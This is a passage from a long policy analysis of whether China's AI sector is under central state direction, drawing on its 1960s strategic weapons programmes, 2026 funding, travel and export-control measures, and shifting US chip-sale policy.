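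The decision on when to hold China's first nuclear test passed from the commission through Zhou Enlai to Mao. The commission met for two days in September 1964 to discuss the date, and Zhou (1964) set out the choices in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*. China could test that autumn, wait until spring and combine the test with an air drop, or delay for strategic reasons until it had built a second set of bases. Mao chose the autumn: "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." According to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, only eight people were to know the timing, and the test site had a direct telephone line to Zhou's office. The bomb exploded on 16 October.

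Two years later, the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party, was wrecking much of the government. On 27 October 1966, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory. Some Western writers have since said that the radical youths called Red Guards launched it, perhaps without permission. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, shows from Chinese histories that Mao and Zhou authorised the test, and that Zhou chaired the deciding meeting in March, before the upheaval began. The leaders worried that Red Guards would seize the train carrying the warheads and delay the test. This is the opposite of the error Jervis described, because outsiders mistook a deliberate decision by the leadership for disorder.

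Zhou did a great deal to keep the programmes going. He had officials draw up a list of scientists for the state to protect, and sent bodyguards to some of them. He met the feuding factions of the missile ministry more than 30 times. Before the satellite launch in April 1970, the army posted several hundred thousand militiamen along the telephone lines that carried its data. The upheaval devastated aviation, which had no such patron.

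The protection was only partial. Rival factions split the nuclear ministry in 1967, and workers at nuclear bases went hungry. According to the official history, China could have launched its satellite by the end of 1968 without the turmoil. Work on an intercontinental missile began in 1965, but the first full-range test came in 1980. The submarine-launched missile programme also had priority, but it made no major technical breakthrough in its first ten years, partly because there was no foreign solid-fuel rocket to copy. Even these favoured industries were building too many things at once, and in 1977 General Zhang Aiping, who had supervised the first nuclear test, had to cut the plans back to three main projects.

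Erickson relies heavily on official Chinese histories, whose compilers had good reason to praise Zhou and blame the radicals for every failure. Kulacki warns that independent scholars cannot check these histories against the archives. The 1961 order and Zhou's letter are better evidence, because officials wrote them for practical purposes.

American analysts recognised that China was giving priority to nuclear weapons and missiles, but they sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated its speed. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) correctly said that Beijing was prioritising these weapons at the expense of the rest of the economy. It also reported a probable plutonium reactor at Baotou, and analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. China used enriched uranium instead and was ready sooner than they expected. The CIA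 later blamed some of its errors on underrating what Chinese engineers could do without Soviet help. But in 1967 McNamara said that China might test a long-range missile that year, when the first flight test was at least four years away. China put its first two intercontinental missiles into silos in 1981. Halperin and Stone note that the American government had used the expected Chinese missiles to justify building missile defences.

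The story appeals to today's Chinese leaders because a poor country built advanced technology after a superpower cut off its help, and the party could take the credit. In 1999 Jiang Zemin's government gave medals to 23 of the scientists. Xi Jinping has applied the same idea to AI. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he said China should use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide to develop AI and overcome its weaknesses in high-end chips and basic software. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says epoch-making technological transformation of AI* (2026) reports that he called for a "whole-of-nation" approach again early this year.

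Xi's officials propose a modified version of the 1960s system. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, companies now help shape the strategy, and officials judge projects partly by whether anyone uses the results. Mao's weapons builders did not have companies to consult or a market to satisfy.

### What made central direction possible

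The Soviet bomb, the Soviet biological programme and China's strategic weapons each had one customer, the state, which would take the product at almost any price. Their managers knew what they had to deliver, and a test would show whether it worked. Each programme also had a sponsor who could overrule ministers, and it had first claim on scarce resources such as engineers, uranium and food.

Viktor Glushkov's computer network, in the Soviet Union during the same decades, had thousands of customers but no sponsor willing to overrule the finance minister. How tightly a government directs a project therefore depends on the project as well as the country, and AI includes several very different kinds of project.

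Chipmaking fits the old pattern best. A machine that can print circuits of a given fineness is a definite product, and the Dutch company ASML already sells such machines, so China's engineers know they can be built, just as Beria's engineers knew that an atomic bomb could be. Xi has named chips as a priority, and the state can move engineers and press Chinese firms to buy from Chinese factories. The fit is still imperfect, because a bomb has to work once, whatever it costs, while a chip factory must turn out millions of chips with few defects, at a price that many customers will pay. Companies also scramble for the money, as usual. One chip company in Wuhan planned to invest more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed around 2020 without starting production.

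Frontier models are hard to develop through a state-directed programme, mostly because of the product itself. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Chinese officials are backing several routes to it. The laboratories also sell to millions of customers and earn money the state would have to replace if it took them over. But advanced chips are scarce, and in principle Beijing could allocate them as it once allocated engineers. The clearest sign of a real national project would be an order like the one in 1961, this time moving named researchers out of Alibaba and ByteDance and giving one laboratory first claim on the country's chips. Any such order would probably be secret, though its effects on the companies would be hard to hide.

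A narrower military project would meet the conditions more easily. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software has one customer, and that customer can tell whether it works. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can hide military work for years inside an organisation that also does ordinary civilian business, so a lack of public evidence for such a project means little. Training a very large model would be harder to hide, because it takes a huge data centre and enough power to run it.

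Spreading AI through the economy fits the pattern worst. Hospitals, car factories and county governments want different things, and no single test shows whether the effort has succeeded. Officials can order a state company to buy an AI system, but they cannot easily make the system useful. A tightly run project to build chipmaking machines would therefore be poor evidence that anyone is directing the model companies or the hospitals' purchases. China could still do well at spreading AI, because adoption may not need central direction.

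### Why a list of errors gives no error rate

Adding more famous mistakes to either side of the argument would not show which kind is more common, because people investigate surprises. If an agency made 200 estimates and got 180 right, the 20 errors would be enough for several books, and hardly anyone would write about the correct estimates.

Alex Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that he compared American, British and German intelligence estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War with what those programmes were actually doing. By his count, the American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while the continental European ones were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. The overestimate of Iraq in 2003, perhaps the best-known error, was a rare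 exception.

Other scholars have concluded that American agencies tended to overpredict nuclear proliferation, and *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes a mixed record. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Analysts can overestimate the chance that a country will seek the bomb and still underestimate the progress of the countries that do, so the result depends on which kind of estimate a researcher counts.

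Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse with large and complex programmes and with those that imported a lot, and better where international inspectors had access. China's AI effort is very large, has relied on foreign chips, and isn't open to international inspectors. If the same patterns hold, outsiders will probably misjudge it more often than they misjudged nuclear programmes, but the patterns don't show whether they will overestimate or underestimate it.

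For a fair sample, researchers would take every estimate of a given kind that an agency made in a period chosen before they looked at the results, rather than start with the surprises. Each estimate would have to be definite enough to be wrong. The online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* counts only testable assessments and lists how many there were for each country. Researchers would also have to judge many estimates together. As *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains, a general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. If generals win about 70 per cent of the battles in which they say this, they are judging well.

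Wohlstetter's study comes close to this design because it uses all the long-term predictions in one series of documents. But it covers only one rival and one kind of quantity, and a count of predicted missile interceptors would have given the opposite result. Counting estimates also leaves out programmes that no outsider noticed, which researchers can find only in the rival's own archives.

Neither study helps much with the question of whether a rival acts as one, because Bollfrass scored estimates of progress towards a weapon and Wohlstetter scored estimates of numbers. To answer it, researchers would need past statements about who was in charge, such as a claim that two institutes answered to the same committee, and records that later showed whether they did. Analysts of Chinese AI could start now by recording dated forecasts, for example of whether Beijing will transfer chips from one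 company to another before the end of 2027, and later publishing how every one turned out.

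## How much control Beijing has taken since 2025

Between April and October 2026 the Chinese government blocked the sale of an AI company to Meta, made leading researchers get approval before travelling abroad, bought shares in model developers and drafted export controls on AI. These measures are the best recent evidence that China's AI sector is coming under central control. But most of them let officials stop people, companies or technology from leaving the country, which a government can do without deciding what any laboratory works on.

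### State shareholders

Until April 2026, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek paid for all of the lab's work. In May, the *Financial Times* reported that China's main state chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* called this the clearest sign yet that Beijing had chosen DeepSeek as a central bet, and predicted that the company would become less independent.

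The state played a much smaller part when DeepSeek's first external funding round closed in June. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund 1 billion. DeepSeek was valued at more than 350 billion yuan after the round, according to a company filing described in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), so the state fund bought less than 0.3 per cent of it.

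The state fund did get better terms than the other outside investors, who had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state fund invested in DeepSeek directly, has votes and can sell at any time, according to a report by The Information carried in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Reuters could not verify the report. In any case, the fund's votes cannot outweigh Liang's, since he controlled about 84 per cent of the company before the round.

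A tiny stake can still matter in China. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. But the government already has an intelligence law and a mobilisation law, so it hardly needs a 0.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek to influence the company's founder. The stake probably does more to give officials a better view of DeepSeek's affairs and a claim on its loyalty than to give them control.

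The state's role has grown since then. In October DeepSeek held a second funding round, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that the company had doubled its target to about 100 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Tencent and CATL, both private companies, were again reportedly among the largest investors.

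Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, also has new state shareholders. They include a Beijing AI fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and the telecom operator China Mobile, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Cheng describes a "national team" gathering around a few national champions, firms that a government backs to represent the country in a strategic industry, but a state newspaper would naturally present such purchases as one strategy. Meituan's venture arm led the funding round, and Alibaba and Tencent already owned shares. The cities of Beijing and Shanghai compete for AI companies, so their funds may each have invested in Moonshot for local reasons.

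The national fund does not appear to be building up one laboratory. In August it agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to National Business Daily's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026). That is more than it invested in DeepSeek in June. The fund received a buyback right, the sort of protection a cautious investor asks for, as did a robotics company that joined on the same day. The Kling and DeepSeek stakes together use 4 per cent of the fund's 60 billion yuan.

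Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) compares the national fund with two others that count as national-level, one connected with the internet regulator and the other with China Mobile, and concludes that their AI investments look nothing alike. An industry ministry official said on 19 October that the national fund had backed a number of good projects, but did not name them or say how much the fund had invested.

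### Keeping researchers and companies at home

In May 2026, government agencies began requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The government had restricted some people's travel for years, but it now treated employees of private AI firms as strategically important. New State Council regulations have since given the practice a firmer legal basis by expressly allowing officials to restrict travel in cases involving technology exports, according to *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, by the law firm CMS.

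The limits apply to leaving China. A DeepSeek engineer may need permission to attend a conference in Vancouver but can leave for ByteDance. Companies inside China still poach one another's researchers, and there has been no public order like the one in 1961 that moved named specialists to the ministry building China's atomic bomb.

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had already moved its business out of China when Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Chinese government vetoed the sale at the end of April. During its review, it also barred the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief researcher, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Officials also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had gone abroad had broken export rules.

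The veto is the clearest case of Beijing overriding a company's commercial interests. Visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July heard that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, which *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes as unconfirmed. If the report is right, the state ruled out Meta as an owner and let the market find another, which looks less like a plan.

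### The export rules

The Commerce Ministry has discussed strict limits on foreign access to China's best models, but the measures that followed have so far been much milder. In June its officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Knobloch, again citing Reuters, reports that they discussed limits on both closed and open-weight models, possibly only on future ones. They also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may finance AI start-ups. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a *Financial Times* account in which the ministry wanted to limit foreigners' downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data, while still letting foreigners use the models online. In May a group of legal experts had suggested that the most capable models might stay in China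 or not be made public at all, but that was only their proposal.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or can export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence to export techniques for finding software flaws with AI.

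The draft changes little for most ordinary business. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in published answers to journalists that companies releasing technology as open source would get automatic licences and could export almost as soon as they filed. The rules would not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreigners using a restricted model through a website, app or API. They would apply when a company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but lower-risk cases, such as installing it on the company's own overseas cloud, would also get automatic licences.

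Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that AI companies could keep selling as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

The controls were still a proposal when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described them on 2 November, with public comment open until 15 November. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, and must do so until the final catalogue takes effect. They must give the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the approximate price. They must also register when control of the technology passes to a foreign owner, which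 would cover a sale like that of Manus. Officials therefore already have the information they would need to refuse an export, and they can later stop granting licences automatically.

Bargaining with industry may explain why the rules became milder. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before drafting. Graylin and colleagues point out that Chinese users pay little for text models, so laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers, and a ban on overseas access would have cost them a great deal. Chinese leaders may also have wanted openness anyway, which would have led to the same draft. Xi Jinping praised open source at the Shanghai conference in July, and cheap open models win users abroad.

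### Companies and agencies that pull apart

At that conference, a month after the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Graylin thought the laboratories might not know about the policy, officials might disagree about it, or it might be narrower than press reports suggested. The October draft best fits a narrower policy, because it puts almost no limits on open release. Officials may still have disagreed, with those who wanted more losing the argument.

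The laboratory heads also had a reason to play down state pressure. Chinese participants most often asked for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for it. A company trying to convince Washington that it is independent would not want to reveal that the Commerce Ministry has been telling it what to do.

Plans to expand abroad also make some firms wary of state money. Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but Graylin found that these firms often resist because state ownership can harm them abroad. So Beijing's wish to own part of the industry conflicts with its wish to spread Chinese AI worldwide. DeepSeek's partnership, which kept most investors at a distance, suggests that founders with enough bargaining power can set many of the terms.

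Companies and officials have disagreed longest over Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, although several firms had planned to buy tens of thousands. When Washington allowed sales of the better H200, the Chinese government restricted imports of that too. So far, these restrictions have not persuaded China's best laboratories to do without Nvidia. According to Graylin and colleagues, laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners outside China. The city of Beijing has also been using computing vouchers to help companies rent foreign chips.

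The measures also come from many agencies. The Commerce Ministry led the June talks and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The science ministry co-signed the October draft, the industry ministry speaks for the national fund, and the internet regulator approves chatbots and has intervened over chips. This overlap doesn't prove conflict, since Washington also spreads such work among departments. Chinese agencies quarrelled openly in 2017 over who should run AI policy, but the evidence from 2026 shows division of labour at least as clearly as rivalry.

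### Forbidding and directing

As far as outsiders can see, Beijing is not using its 2026 measures to direct AI research by deciding which laboratories get chips, which researchers work together or which methods they try. DeepSeek is raising private money and building its own data centre in Ulanqab to get more computing power, which it would not need to do if officials were assigning it chips. According to Graylin and colleagues, the company is moving towards models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks AGI requires this, and nothing suggests a ministry chose that route.

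Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the state's influence is greater than this implies. In The Wire China, she compares the government to a digital platform, which attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and then makes it hard for them to leave. She sees the stake in DeepSeek as a way to coordinate its products with the rest of the Chinese industry, above all with Huawei's chips. If popular open models run well on those chips, more people will buy the chips.

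Her comparison fits the travel limits and the Manus veto very well, but the DeepSeek example is weaker. DeepSeek launched its V4 models, reportedly adapted to Huawei's chips, on 24 April, and the state fund did not invest until June, so its shareholding cannot have caused the adaptation. Import restrictions and American export controls are more likely causes, and a company worried about losing access to Nvidia would have wanted an alternative without being told to find one.

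Government restrictions influence research. If officials limit imports of American chips, engineers spend months making models work on Chinese ones, and companies look for methods that need less computing power. But each company still chooses among the remaining options, and the companies will probably choose differently. Restrictions can push the whole industry away from Nvidia without making laboratories share what they have learned.

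The distinction would matter less if one of them built AGI, since the party could demand a copy anyway. The 2026 measures have also made it easier for Beijing to keep such a model and its inventors in China. People who worry mainly about who would own AGI therefore have more reason for concern than in 2024, but there is little new evidence of a coordinated sprint.

### A forecast from April 2025

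In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In its account of mid-2026, China's leader, who has long preferred factories to software companies, accepts that the country is losing the race to AGI and commits fully to the race. The state begins to nationalise AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent. A huge data centre goes up beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in a secure zone where researchers will eventually live and work.

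The scenario is useful because it gives dates and quantities that events can contradict.

| *AI 2027*, for mid-2026 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American one | The best Chinese models are some months behind |
| China's leader commits fully to a race to AGI | The Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI |
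| The state starts to nationalise research and gets companies to share their algorithms | State funds hold small stakes, and companies still compete for customers and researchers |
| One group of companies uses almost half of China's AI computing power | More than 500 centres and several large companies share it |
| More than 80 per cent of new AI chips go to one secure zone | DeepSeek is building a data centre of its own, as are other companies |
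| Researchers will later move into the zone | Some researchers need approval to travel abroad |

The forecast was right about the gap between the two countries, and right that the government would start to guard its researchers and technology. It also treated centralisation as a decision Beijing had yet to make, which was more accurate than claims at the time that a single national project already existed. But it has so far been wrong on the central question of whether that project would begin in 2026.

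Part of the forecast could still come true, because in the scenario the best researchers do not finish merging into one group until 2027. A secret order might also exist, but moving almost half of a country's AI chips would show up in shortages, cancelled contracts and company complaints to investors. Instead, DeepSeek's investors were arguing over how much of a private funding round they could have.

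The scenario also predicted that the government would either stay out or take over. Chinese officials have instead taken a middle course, registering exports and vetting travel while private shareholders pay for most of the research.

### The *Qiushi* article

In *AI 2027*, China's leader comes to believe in AGI before he takes control. The closest public sign of such a belief in Beijing is the November 2026 article in *Qiushi* that warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

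Observers disagree about how far this article represents the leadership's views. The party controls what its main journal, *Qiushi*, prints on sensitive subjects, so the article shows at least that the subject is now acceptable. A speech by Xi in *Qiushi* is policy, but an article by somebody else may be an argument that the editors want officials to consider and that no one has to act on.

Other evidence is mixed. A month earlier, the Commerce Ministry had justified its export rules partly by the need to keep AI under human control, but it was discussing software that writes malicious code, a more familiar danger than an AI with its own goals. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said in July that regulators cared mostly about information security and political content, and that hardly any laboratory prioritized the risk of losing control of AI. Opinion may have changed since then, or the article's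 view may be a minority one.

Even if Chinese leaders share the view, the article does not show what they would do about it. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion might want to get there first or to stop anyone from getting there, and either aim would give them a reason to control the laboratories more closely. The article therefore helps explain how Chinese leaders might come to direct AI research, but it is weaker evidence that they already do.

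### Whether American policy helped bring this about

Critics of race narratives fear that these are a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argue that Americans restricted chips and models because they believed in a unified Chinese AI effort that did not exist, and that the restrictions gave Beijing a reason to unify.

The timing gives the argument some support. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the American government would use it against China. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Chinese ministry held its talks the same month. Reports don't say whether the talks started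 before or after the American order, so the timing alone doesn't show who was reacting to whom.

China's Commerce Ministry called the revision of its technology export rules routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. It said all the major economies had imposed export controls on such technologies to some degree, and China was following international practice. A government has an interest in saying this about any restriction it wants. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats the rules as a move in the competition with Washington.

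The link is clearest in chips. The national AI fund got its first money from the chip fund, and Zhang thinks both are meant to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. American controls made that dependence dangerous and gave companies such as DeepSeek a reason to work with Huawei, which brought them closer to the state's plans without anyone ordering it.

But the Chinese government wanted more control over technology before Americans began talking about a race to AGI. Xi's government started to concentrate research money in stronger institutions in 2016. The export catalogue has existed since 2001, and the October draft would add 17 solar and biomedical technologies and 23 AI technologies. Race narratives about AGI can hardly explain controls on how to make solar cells. A more general wish to keep valuable technology at home explains both the solar and the AI controls. The veto on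 the sale of Manus also came about six weeks before Washington restricted Anthropic's models.

Beijing has not relaxed its controls when Washington has relaxed its own, as Beijing's limits on the H200 showed. The United States had partly lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models by July, but the Chinese ministry still published its draft in October. The draft was milder than the ideas from June.

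American controls probably affected when Beijing acted and how hard it pushed companies towards Chinese chips, but they are less likely to have created Beijing's wish for control. An effect of the race talk itself, apart from the controls it helped to justify, is even harder to find. Mythos would have alarmed Chinese security officials even without American talk of a race, because a rival government might have used it to attack Chinese networks.

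Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy also requires the false belief to come true. Some Americans believed that China was in a single directed race to AGI, and this has come only partly true. China now guards its researchers and technology more closely, but it has not merged its laboratories. If the critics are even partly right, the travel limits of 2026 are not proof that China was always a single competitor, since they may be partly a response to actions Washington took on that assumption.

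## How divided the United States is, and how Beijing reads it

Chinese analysts have the same problem with the United States that American analysts have with China. The leading American laboratories compete for customers and researchers, and California and New York have passed their own laws on companies that develop frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for a single national AI policy, which he said would stop China from "easily" catching up, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's took effect the next month.

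Members of Congress have pushed their own proposals for chip controls. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of American chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article from December, still urged the Senate to pass the bill. By then the Speaker of the House also backed separate limits on exports of the chips themselves.

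### The reversals on chip sales

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring companies to get a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and officials normally refused. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 too, fearing that Chinese buyers would use it in supercomputers, according to Channels TV's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

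Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. In July the administration let sales to China resume. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, defended the decision on Fox News by saying that China would make its own chips if it didn't buy American ones (quoted in Semafor). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In August the government arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought the arrangement was a one-off product of the trade talks with Beijing.

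In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), some officials denied that there was a new strategy. They said the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to guide export controls, which left policy to the president's whims. One former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Licence approvals at the Commerce Department had almost stopped, and tens of thousands of applications were waiting. The backlog deprived Chinese companies of chips and tools, just as a deliberate tightening would have.

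In December 2025, after agreeing a trade truce with Xi in South Korea, Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had argued for selling chips, while several lawmakers and former White House advisers called the decision disastrous. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), saw it as a sign that the administration was becoming more dovish towards China. The Commerce Department's formal rule, issued in January, required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers. In the same week, the House voted to tighten the rules on remote use of chips.

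For months hardly any H200 chips reached China. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, Wang and Delach's analysis of the Chinese debate about the H200, reports that by early February the State Department was delaying exports by asking for stricter conditions and a security review. Chinese customs authorities also blocked the chip, telling agents within days of the American approval that it could not enter the country, according to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026). Beijing then authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of them, but the companies did not immediately place orders. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

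Kessler was also pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's November article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The department eventually approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies tied to the Chinese military.

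In November, Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. The rule limits sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Lutnick thought buyers were especially likely to pass chips on.

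Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and praised their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The following week, Nvidia's board, which had ruled out Huang's return, reinstated him after Trump intervened. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026), the reinstatement was a blow to officials who favour a tough line on China, but Trump also kept the new restrictions, which Huang's allies had opposed for months.

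### One plan, as seen from Beijing

An analyst who knew only these decisions could read them as a strategy for keeping China behind, but anyone who knows who lobbied whom will find it hard to see a plan in them.

| American decision | Its place in a single containment plan |
|---|---|
| Block the H20 (April 2025) | Cut off companies that had built their systems around it |
| Allow the H20 again (July 2025) | Make them depend on American chips and software |
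| Take a share of sales (August 2025) | Make Chinese customers help to pay for America's lead |
| Allow the H200 but nothing newer (December 2025) | Take customers from Huawei while keeping the best chips |
| Delay the licences (February 2026) | Make it hard for Chinese companies to plan |
| Restrict foreign data centres (November 2026) | Close the main legal way round the controls |

Many Chinese commentators read the H200 decision much like this. According to The Star, they called it a Trojan horse meant to make China dependent on American technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought Washington was moving to "a more volatile, transactional model of tech containment", in which it would block the best technology and sell what it could control. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought the decision was mainly meant to slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry, though he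 said it might also reflect commercial pragmatism or even goodwill. Chen Li of Anbound, a think tank in Beijing, called such changes tactical. She said the core goal was still to keep America a generation ahead, and did not expect a new president to change that much.

They had good evidence for part of this. Lutnick had said on television in 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". This angered Chinese officials, who quickly told companies not to buy the H20. So some members of the administration did want Chinese companies to depend on American chips. But the officials behind the April block and the State Department's delays may have wanted something else.

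Also, if blocking a chip and selling it both count as containment, no decision about chips could count against Sun's view. American analysts had the same problem with Iraq, when they treated both cooperation and obstruction as deception. Washington could test Sun's view by selling China its best chips without conditions. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the gap in computing power will keep growing unless Washington takes a step like that.

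Chinese government statements treat Washington as a single actor more plainly than the scholars do. The day after the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the rule a departure from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Both statements treat a rule from Lutnick's department as a breach of Trump's word. But this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe, since any government would hold another to its president's promises, even if it knew he had lost an argument at home.

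Chinese officials can see American divisions when it suits them. In the summer of 2026, American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions. In a reply translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce called this "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". But the spokesperson also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, and urged American officials to listen to rational voices in industry. The reply presents America both as a hegemon and as a country whose companies disagree with their government.

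Wang and Delach also cite a December 2025 commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, which argued that a temporary easing could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused. Some Chinese commentators even speculated that the whole system of export controls was starting to crumble. Chen Li accepted that companies lobby, but thought they were only "seeking commercial room within established security boundaries". Chinese writers often see the quarrel and conclude that it is about the means rather than the aim.

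Other Chinese writers focus less on how Washington makes decisions. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan as an effort to consolidate American leadership. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay, Di Dongsheng urges China to use open-source technology and low prices to win over other countries. Di's advice makes sense whether or not Washington is united, because American companies will compete for those markets either way.

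All of this is public writing, and nobody seems to have published a survey asking Chinese officials how united they think the American government is. People probably write differently for a state newspaper than for a minister, so officials in Beijing may be more or less aware of American quarrels than the public writing suggests.

### Washington and its laboratories

In two disputes in 2026, the American government took more control of AI companies while its agencies and courts disagreed about how far it could go.

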